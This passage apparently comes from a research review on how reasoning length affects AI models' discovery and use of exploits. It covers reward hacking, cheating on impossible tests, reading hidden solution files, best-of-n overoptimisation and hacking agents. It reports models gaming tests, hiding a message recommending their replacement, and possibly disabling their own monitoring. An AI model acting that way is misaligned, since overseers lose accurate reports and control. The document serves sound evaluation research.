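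Several agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would, which means they were building on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens into three sessions, each about long enough for the agent to start slowing down. The result was 264 points better than one long session and 355 points better than ten short ones. On a programming-contest problem, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the agents did not slow down for lack of better solutions to find.

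None of these comparisons used hacking tasks. For hacking agents, the number of tokens used per success falls at first as the budget grows, which is evidence that a successful attack takes some minimum amount of work. But the available results don't show at what budget several shorter attacks would become better than one long one.

### What the curves count

Except for Liu and colleagues' ratings, nearly all these curves count solved tasks with a known answer. A capture-the-flag run ends when the agent submits the right flag, and a second way of reaching the same flag doesn't raise the score. The logarithmic curves therefore don't show that the number of distinct new exploits agents find grows logarithmically with tokens, even though Böhme and Falk found that shape for discoveries in fuzzing.

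Capture-the-flag tests also give each task its own token budget, and the agent knows there is something to find. An agent looking for all the flaws in one program has a single budget for the whole search and doesn't know how many there are. It might exploit one flaw quickly and then spend the rest of its tokens rediscovering it.

A model may also score low because it refuses the task. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench run before using any tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of them. Their success rates of 0% and 9.4% are therefore weak evidence of what they could have found.

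AISI's newest test is closer to an open search. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking disabled, both GPT-6 models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The success rate doesn't measure how many different routes the models found, so a discovery curve would require comparing the routes and counting the distinct ones.

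## Does longer reasoning turn up more unintended strategies?

In capture-the-flag tests, the evaluator wants the model to find exploits. Fewer experiments measure how often models use unwanted exploits, and hardly any of those vary reasoning effort. The most direct one, by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, found somewhat more specification gaming at high effort than at low effort. It measured how often models used the exploits built into each task, not how many different exploits they found.

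### The same models at low and high effort

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared effort levels in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI across eight scenarios. These include the task with the empty file, a sales agent that can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, and an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement. For three of the models, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For the other three, the comparison used the developers' own low and high settings.

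Averaged over the settings, all six models gamed more often at high effort, and OpenAI's models showed the largest increases. For three models, the error bars overlapped. If effort made no difference, all six rates would rise by chance only about once in 64 experiments, so higher effort probably does increase gaming in these settings. But every model faced the same eight settings, so the shared increase is weaker evidence about other tasks.

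The averages also combine opposite effects. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales task, the Claude models gamed less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more. Some of these reversals may be noise. The sales task had 100 runs per condition, and at rates of around 30%, two such conditions can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

The two Claude models could also answer without reasoning, and their rate of gaming was then highest or tied for highest. The rate fell when they reasoned a little and rose again when they reasoned more. Both mechanisms mentioned earlier, reconsidering a reflex and planning an exploit, could be at work, but the experiment didn't test this.

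Nor does it reveal the shape of the curve, since 2,480 and 16,000 tokens are less than three doublings apart.

### Related behaviour goes both ways

Studies of other kinds of misbehaviour disagree about whether reasoning increases or reduces it. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models were less likely to choose deception in realistic scenarios when they reasoned first, and continued reasoning made them more honest still. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compared four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, and reports that reasoning led to more misaligned answers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined the internal activations of models partly trained on examples of reward hacking. Written reasoning strengthened the internal signs of hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models.

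*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) reports tasks on which the same models gave worse answers when they reasoned for longer. The five main tasks measure accuracy or prediction error, so worse results on them show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not that it uncovers exploits. The paper also includes 15 safety-relevant tasks from earlier work.

Developers' reports could supply more evidence, since developers already run their models at several effort levels. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's testing, plots performance against reasoning effort. But in an August 2026 update, OpenAI said it runs its safety evaluations at its lowest reasoning settings, because most usage is at those settings, and its capability evaluations at the maximum. The safety scores therefore give little information about behaviour at high effort.

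### Comparisons between models

Most published rates of specification gaming come from comparing different models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any solution that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. Reasoning models ran at medium effort or with a budget of 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show how more reasoning would affect the rate of cheating.

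Bondarenko and colleagues also compared models in their 2025 chess experiment, and reported gaming by reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. METR's 2025 examples of reward hacking likewise compare models from several developers. In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

Newer models sometimes game tasks less than older ones. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, though it could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

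Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones are a poor guide to the effect of reasoning length because the models also differ in training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach models to reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after such training, and gaming rose by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier rate. A reasoning model may therefore game more than an ordinary one because of what its training rewarded, even if the extra tokens have no effect.

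### Hard tasks produce both long reasoning and cheating

Sorting one model's runs by tokens used doesn't show whether longer reasoning causes more cheating. A model that can't find an honest solution keeps trying, which lengthens the run, and it may also be more likely to cheat. Long runs would then contain more cheating even if length itself made no difference.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how difficulty affects cheating in multi-step data and programming tasks. The harder versions had more data, misleading files and tighter limits, but offered the same exploits. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls (actions such as running a command) on the harder versions and 12 on the easier ones. Pooling the two versions could therefore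 show more cheating where the work was longer, even though nobody had changed the models' reasoning effort.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because exploits often take fewer steps than honest solutions. In one of Thaman's tasks, an honest search through a log took about eight tool calls, while o3 used two to copy the answers from a file meant for the grader. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses this difference to detect hidden exploits by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and checking how early the model could earn the reward. A model that could earn it suspiciously early probably used a loophole.

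Difficulty doesn't always increase cheating, either. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that even a cheater may need longer to understand the code in a hard task. This is compatible with Thaman's result because difficulty in Thaman's tasks made honest work harder but left the exploits unchanged. The impossible tasks had no honest solution, so difficulty could only make cheating harder.

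Comparing runs of the same task controls for difficulty, but not for the other reasons some runs get long. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studied how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. For each question, it compared answers with more reasoning than the median to those with less. Answers with naturally longer reasoning were more inconsistent, and this difference was much larger than the one from assigning different reasoning budgets. Perhaps a run that has gone wrong tends to become long.

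A sound experiment therefore assigns the budget at random, keeps the model, task and prompt the same, and compares runs by the budget they received rather than the tokens they used. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to this by setting the effort themselves. Such experiments need many runs when gaming is rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in gaming from 5% to 8% requires about 1,050 runs at each of two settings.

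Even in a randomised experiment, the result could have several causes. More reasoning might help a model notice an exploit, make it more willing to use one, or help it carry one out. A very small budget might also end the run before the model submits anything, which would look like good behaviour.

### Choosing the best of n answers

The mathematics is clearest for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Here, n is the effort. If the score measures quality imperfectly, a larger n produces better answers but also answers whose scores are too high.

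The usual measure of how strongly this selection changes the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. The formula takes three steps, assuming that no two answers tie:

1. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if it is one of the n samples and the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1).
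2. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u.
3. For the winner of n samples, log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n−1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7, so selection pressure grows logarithmically with effort.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this pressure affects quality. They used one reward model, a model that rates answers, as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and selected answers by the imitators' scores. The gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are fitted constants. It rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The whole gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times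 its value at the peak. If the peak came at 100 answers, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million answers, so the decline can be slow.

An invented example shows how rare exploits can cause this rise and fall. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score measures it perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is an exploit, which has a quality of 0 but scores just above 1.

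| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality | Chance that the winner is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 63% |

The model produces exploits at the same rate throughout, and only the selection changes. Someone watching the score alone would see steady improvement, even as true quality fell by more than half between 100 and 1,000 answers.

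Later researchers found the same effect elsewhere. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defined reward hacking as occurring when true reward falls beyond some threshold while measured reward keeps rising. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, but it kept improving with a more cautious way of selecting answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of training data behind the scoring model to the formula, which then explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments.

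A common remedy is choosing at random among the high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with robot-control models that chose among 75 candidates, on 60 test cases with ten repetitions each. Random selection helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness gave the best results for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

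### More attempts and longer searches by coding agents

A coding agent resembles best-of-n when it writes several versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search software instead selected another version the agent had written, a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

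Across Zhao and colleagues' 30 programming tasks, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the worst gaps often grew. Effort here means search steps, each of which can contain a lot of reasoning. The gap also includes more than deliberate exploits such as the stored answers, which were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together.

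An earlier version of the work gives figures for GPU code. The agent saw how fast each piece of code ran alone, while a hidden test measured the speed of a complete training job. The gap between visible and hidden success rates widened from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a shift from real improvements towards exploiting the visible measure. But the gap would also widen if the agent improved the visible score on more tasks while the same proportion of those gains failed to carry over to the hidden test. If that proportion were 73%, for instance, the gap would widen by this much as the share of tasks with a visible gain rose from 36% to 79%.

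Repeated attempts with feedback had a smaller effect on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, where allowing multiple submissions raised the average cheating rate on one set from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect on some of them, and cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An evaluation may not contain a single example of a very rare exploit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such behaviour at large scale from a small test. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the behaviour, even when p is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few tries. Then they study how the largest p grows with the number of queries.

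In their model, −log p for the worst query falls as a power law in the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The factor is then two thirds, which gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

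Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

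The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The method also requires a good estimate of each query's probability, which can take a huge number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number by steering a model to produce harmful answers more often and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

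These forecasts concern one specified behaviour as the number of queries grows. They don't count behaviours that nobody has thought of or predict how p changes when a model reasons for longer. An investigator could estimate p for a known exploit at several effort settings, but would still need the species estimators described earlier to judge how many unknown exploits remain.

### The curve nobody seems to have plotted

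No published study appears to plot the number of distinct exploits a model finds against the length of its reasoning, though this is the curve most needed for the comparison with vulnerability discovery.

Several data sets contain some of the data needed to answer this question. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports 3,632 successful exploit runs on 331 tasks, about 11 per task, by agents told to look for ways to pass tests without doing the task as intended. It sorts the runs into broad categories, the largest of which, with 2,243 runs, covers programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Sorting each task's runs into distinct exploits could show how the number of exploits found grows with repeated attempts, but not how it grows with longer reasoning.

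*BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs. Of those 314 runs, 80 contained more than one independent exploit episode, though two episodes in one run may use the same kind of exploit. The exploits tended to appear in the middle of a run, which suggests that agents need to do some work before they find or use an exploit, as human attackers need a learning phase.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closest to counting distinct exploits. EleutherAI trained two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen less than 5%. A curve based only on unprompted exploits would therefore have made Qwen look far worse than GPT-OSS at finding them, although the two did about equally well when told to look.

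## What would steady growth or saturation mean for longer deliberation?

Nobody has measured the discovery curve of a reasoning model, so any prediction of its shape has to start from the curves for software. Those curves are a good guide only if a model's deliberation works like the searches that produced them. Deliberation differs from those searches in at least four ways, each of which could change the curve's shape.

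### A search that remembers

A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use the results of earlier inputs, so each new input has the same chance of hitting a particular bug. But a model's reasoning builds on earlier steps. After 50,000 tokens, the model may have read the grading code and found loose checks, so its next 1,000 tokens may be far more likely to produce an exploit than its first 1,000 were. The curve would then get steeper as effort grows, which the mixture formula doesn't allow.

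Coverage-guided fuzzers, like reasoning models, have a memory, yet the curves Böhme and Falk measured for them were still roughly logarithmic. Böhme also found that the bias from learning is greatest early in a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow. A model working on a small task may similarly learn most of what it can about the scoring in its first few thousand tokens.

A fuzzer's memory is much cruder than a model's, though. It consists of saved inputs, whereas a model can draw general conclusions. If a model concludes that the grader never reads the content of an answer, for example, it may find several exploits at once. Sudden jumps like the one in libxml2 could therefore be more common in reasoning. Memory can also flatten the curve if a model settles on its first plan and uses the rest of its budget to refine it.

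In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, including a file that contained the solution, and had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones. The models often took several games to open the file for the first time, but after that they almost always cheated again. The number of games with cheating would therefore keep rising after the first discovery, even though the models had found only one distinct exploit.

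### Checking an exploit without running it

When a fuzzer tests an input, the program either crashes or it doesn't, so the fuzzer doesn't have to judge whether it has found something. A model that can only think has no such signal, so it may come up with many possible exploits and be wrong about which ones work.

Suppose 1 in 50 of a model's ideas for exploits would work. The model recognises all of those, but it also wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 ideas it would accept 118, of which only 20 work. If the model thinks for longer, it may run out of working exploits but keep accepting ones that don't work. A curve of the exploits it accepts could then keep rising steadily after the curve of working exploits has levelled off.

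Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in ordinary programming. They took programs by various models that had passed a standard set of tests and ran them through more thorough tests, which some failed. Generating more programs doesn't make the standard tests better at rejecting wrong ones, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many programs a model generates. For some weaker models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

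But many models don't have to rely on thought alone. An agent that can run code can often test an exploit in seconds. A model can also use an exploit without checking it, especially when there is no penalty for failing. The lack of a detector should therefore flatten the curve most for models without tools and for exploits that are hard to carry out. Roth and colleagues found such a difference between their planted exploits. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but bugs in the game's rules often helped little, partly because models seemed unable to turn them into wins.

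### Looking for something else

Bug hunters look for bugs and keep looking after they find the first one, whereas a model usually works toward the intended solution. It therefore spends most of its tokens on legitimate attempts and may stop as soon as one succeeds.

If a model spends 1% of its tokens examining the scoring, its discovery curve is a bug hunter's curve stretched 100-fold along the effort axis. Steady growth becomes 100 times slower. Logarithmic growth starts later but still adds the same number of finds each time the tokens double. Stopping has a stronger effect, because a run finds nothing more once it stops. If nearly every run finishes within 20,000 tokens, raising the limit from 100,000 to a million changes almost nothing.

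Neither effect offers much protection when the honest approach fails. The model then has no reason to stop, and it may turn more of its attention to the scoring. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models keep searching in this situation because of how they are trained. Training that rewards only a correct final answer gives the same reward whether the model derived the answer or guessed and checked it, and gives nothing for giving up, so guessing and checking is the better policy. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

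### Flaws that stay in place

Developers repair a program's bugs between searches, but the flaws in a fixed task remain. The task also gains no new flaws, so its discovery curve should level off sooner than that of a program under development.

Leaving loopholes unrepaired can also make a curve level off too early. If 90% of runs end as soon as the model finds the same easy exploit, it can find other exploits only in the remaining 10%. An evaluator would need about ten times as many runs to discover them. Removing each loophole after a model uses it and rerunning the test would avoid this problem.

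The difference is smaller for tasks that stay in use for years, since developers do repair benchmarks and training tasks. But repairs can also do damage, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Testers therefore need a long period without failures after each fix before they can trust it.

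### What each shape would imply

These four differences favor different shapes, so we can't rule out any shape on general grounds. Each would have different consequences for anyone who lets a model think longer.

Under steady growth, the expected number of unintended strategies found rises in proportion to the amount of thought. Short tests would be enough to forecast long runs, but no amount of testing would find every strategy. Steady growth requires an enormous number of rare strategies, which seems more plausible for an open-ended job, such as running a company's accounts, than for a puzzle with a ten-line grader.

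Under logarithmic growth, most finds come early. In the table of four curve shapes, the logarithmic search made 10 of its 17 finds in the first 1% of the effort. But the curve keeps rising indefinitely, so no finite test can find everything.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how little a clean test proves in general. Suppose a system has run for time t₀ without failing, and its failure rate λ is constant but unknown. The argument has three steps:

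1. Before the test, treat all values of λ as equally plausible.
2. A system with rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so the test makes high rates much less plausible than low ones.
3. The chance of surviving for a further time t is e^(−λt) for each rate. Averaged over the rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, it is t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a model has reasoned for 10 million tokens without an unintended strategy appearing, it has a 50% chance of reasoning for another 10 million without one, but only a 9% chance of reasoning for another 100 million without one. A tester who already has good reason to believe such strategies are rare can be more optimistic, but the test adds little support for that belief.

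Logarithmic growth leads to the same kind of formula. If a search makes k independent finds on average each time effort grows by a factor of e, the chance of no new find as effort grows from t₀ to t₀ + t is (t₀/(t₀ + t))^k. With an average of one find per doubling, k is 1.44, so doubling the length of a search has a 37% chance of producing nothing new.

Real curves can lie between steady and logarithmic growth. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command-and-control system, the 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time, when the estimated average wait for the next failure was 289 units. The 130th came after 74,364 units, when the estimated wait was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than 4 times as reliable. Over this period, the number of failures grew roughly as the square root of running time.

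If discovery saturates, a long test can put an upper bound on the risk, but how long it must be depends on how rare the rarest exploit is. Schaeffer and colleagues derived the corresponding result for repeated attempts at a set of problems whose chances of success per attempt are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, down to a minimum α. For large k, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as (1 − α)^k/k, faster than any power law. Until k approaches 1/α, however, the number solved grows roughly logarithmically.

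If the rarest exploit has a 1 in a million chance of turning up in each 1,000 tokens, the curve won't level off until around a billion tokens. A 95% chance of finding that exploit takes 3 billion tokens, and the same chance of finding all of ten equally rare exploits takes 5.3 billion. The evaluator doesn't know how rare the rarest exploit is, so a flat curve is good evidence only about exploits common enough to have turned up in the test.

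The limit also applies only to the same model searching in the same way, since a different tool can still find many bugs after one has saturated. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that testers can't use a failure rate from one environment to predict the rate in another. A limit measured with a plain prompt may therefore not hold when users add new tools or put the model under pressure.

### Plateaus between phases

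When growth comes in phases, a plateau can look like saturation. Thaman's benchmark shows how the structure of a task can produce a jump in exploit rates. Rates were low on tasks with one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off. The jump came at five because, in every family of tasks, the fifth step is the first that involves hidden data or a result that the grader recomputes. An evaluator who had stopped at four steps would have expected a slow, steady rise.

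Those results compare tasks of different lengths, not different amounts of reasoning about the same task. Still, longer reasoning might have a similar effect if it lets an agent reach a stage with new loopholes, for example by finding the folder that holds the grading code. Suppose a run of a million tokens has a 10% chance of reaching such a stage. There would then be a 35% chance that none of ten runs reached it, and the evaluator would see only the plateau. An evaluator could reduce this risk by starting some runs partway through the task.

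### The chance of finding one particular exploit

The number of exploits matters less if one of them is much worse than the others. A made-up summary of a missing file is a nuisance, but an exploit that lets an agent switch off its own monitoring could be a disaster. For a single exploit, the curve is the chance of having found it.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the exploit in each 1,000 tokens of reasoning, independently of the rest. The chance that it has found the exploit then rises as it does for a single bug in fuzzing. The table compares this with an exploit that takes two discoveries in order, such as finding the grader's settings file and then noticing that the agent can edit it. Each discovery has the same 1 in 10,000 chance per 1,000 tokens, and the model remembers the first one.

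| Tokens of reasoning | Exploit needing one discovery | Exploit needing two discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | about 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 63% | 26% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens makes finding the simple exploit about 7 times as likely and finding the two-step exploit about 56 times as likely. Short tests are least likely to reveal complicated exploits like the two-step one. A searcher without memory would have only a 0.01% chance of finding the two-step exploit after 10 million tokens, because it would have to make both discoveries within the same 1,000 tokens.

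The same arithmetic applies to many short runs. At 100,000 tokens, the simple exploit appears in only 1% of runs, but a model that does 1,000 such runs a day would find it about ten times. Jones and colleagues generalise this as an aggregate risk, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behaviour and Π means the product of the terms. They point out that for the most serious behaviours, even one failure can be catastrophic.

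Much of this risk can come from very few tasks. Suppose 9,990 tasks each have a 1 in a million chance of producing the exploit, and ten tasks each have a 1 in 100 chance. The exploit then has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, and the ten tasks account for more than 90% of that chance. A random sample of 100 tasks would probably contain none of the ten.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies extreme-value statistics to this problem, using 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the risk from the worst requests in the other 70%. The set contains 25 wordings of each of 309 requests, so a random split may put versions of the same request in both parts. Forecasting the worst result on unfamiliar tasks would probably be harder.

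### A race between two solutions

Whether longer reasoning leads to more gaming also depends on how quickly the model finds the intended solution. A simple race illustrates this mathematically, but it is not a finding about real models.

Suppose a model stops at the first solution that will score well. In each unit of effort, it has a small constant chance *a* of finding the intended solution and *b* of finding an exploit. The chance that a run has finished after *t* units is 1 − e^(−(a+b)t). Because *a* and *b* stay constant, exploits make up the same share of finished runs, b/(a + b), whatever the budget.

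With *a* at 9% and *b* at 1% per 1,000 tokens, the results are as follows.

| Token limit | Runs that finish | Runs that end in the exploit | Share of finished runs that end in the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 10% |

An evaluator who divides by all runs would therefore report that a larger budget made gaming ten times as common, while one who divides by finished runs would report no effect.

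More time can change the second figure in three situations. One is when the intended solution is out of reach on some tasks. Every finished run on those tasks ends in the exploit, and extra time lets more of those runs finish. Suppose the intended solution is out of reach on half the tasks in a test. The chance of finding the exploit is 0.1% per 1,000 tokens on any task, and the chance of finding the intended solution is 9.9% per 1,000 tokens on the other half.

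| Token limit | Possible tasks finished | Impossible tasks finished | Share of finished runs that end in the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 39% |

The share rises about fifteenfold even though the model's behaviour on each task doesn't change. The easy tasks finish first, so the extra time goes to tasks that can only have a bad outcome.

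Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their programming data. The attempts were independent, yet the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The tasks fell into an easy group, which the models solved within a few attempts, and a hard group, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit for each of the four models they plotted was at most five attempts, even if computing is free. Most of the wrong programs contained ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling an empty list, but the same mechanism would apply to exploits.

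In the second situation, the search continues after a success, as in best-of-n sampling, where a high-scoring exploit can still displace an honest solution. With *b* at 1% per 1,000 tokens, the chance of having found the exploit is 39% after 50,000 tokens and over 99% after 500,000, compared with at most 10% in the race.

The third is that the rates can change during a run. If a model turns to the scoring code after its honest attempts fail, *b* rises, and so does the exploit's share. The share can also fall. Suppose the exploit is available from the start, but the intended solution takes at least 20,000 tokens of work, after which the rates are 9% and 1% as before. Every run that finishes before 20,000 tokens ends in the exploit, but with an unlimited budget only 26% of runs do. Cutting the budget would then increase the exploit's share of finished runs.

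Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to win games honestly and how hard it was to cheat. In one experiment, they made three games harder, for example by reducing the number of Wordle guesses from six to two. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. In another, they made the solution file harder to find. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many decoys. Cheating fell as the file became harder to reach.

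Both results agree with b/(a + b), since the first change lowers *a* and the second lowers *b*. But they don't show that models race the two solutions against each other. In one published trace from a game with two guesses, the model read the game's source code before its first guess, which looks more like a choice of strategy than a lucky find. Looking through the files also didn't use up any turns, so the model gave up very little by searching for an exploit.

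### Finding an exploit and using it

In the race, a model is assumed to use the first exploit it finds, but a model can also find an exploit and not use it. The share of runs that use an exploit is the chance of finding one multiplied by the chance of using it once found. Suppose longer reasoning raises the chance of finding an exploit from 20% to 60% and lowers the chance of using it from 50% to 10%. The share of runs that use an exploit then falls from 10% to 6%, even though the model finds one three times as often. If the chance of use fell only to 30%, the share would rise to 18%.

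Measured gaming rates show only the product of how often a model discovers shortcuts and how often it takes the ones it discovers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), for example, found that GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, and suggests that extra computing helps the model discover them. The rate would also rise if the model became more willing to take shortcuts it had already noticed.

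Longer thought can reduce the use of exploits by giving the model time to recognise that a strategy is unwanted. Roth and colleagues publish a trace in which Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the Wordle program fills in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It decided that using this would break the rules and went back to ordinary guessing. In the same passage, though, it wrote that it was also investigating where the program stored the secret word, which was another possible exploit.

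Instructions can also reduce models' use of exploits. When Roth and colleagues explicitly told five models not to exploit bugs or unintended behaviour, all five cheated less, but some cheating remained.

In the hidden-file experiment, two of the models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the solution file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in no run when they had to look for it. A test with only hidden files would have made them look honest, even though they were willing to use the exploit once they knew where it was. A longer budget might change their behaviour sharply if it led them to start looking.

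Roth and colleagues count opening the solution file as cheating, though they acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, so their measure can't fully separate the two steps either. An evaluator could measure the steps separately by running two tests at each level of reasoning effort. In the first, the model would list every way it can find to score well without doing the task, and the evaluator would check which ones work. In the second, the model would do the task normally, and the evaluator would record which of those exploits it used.
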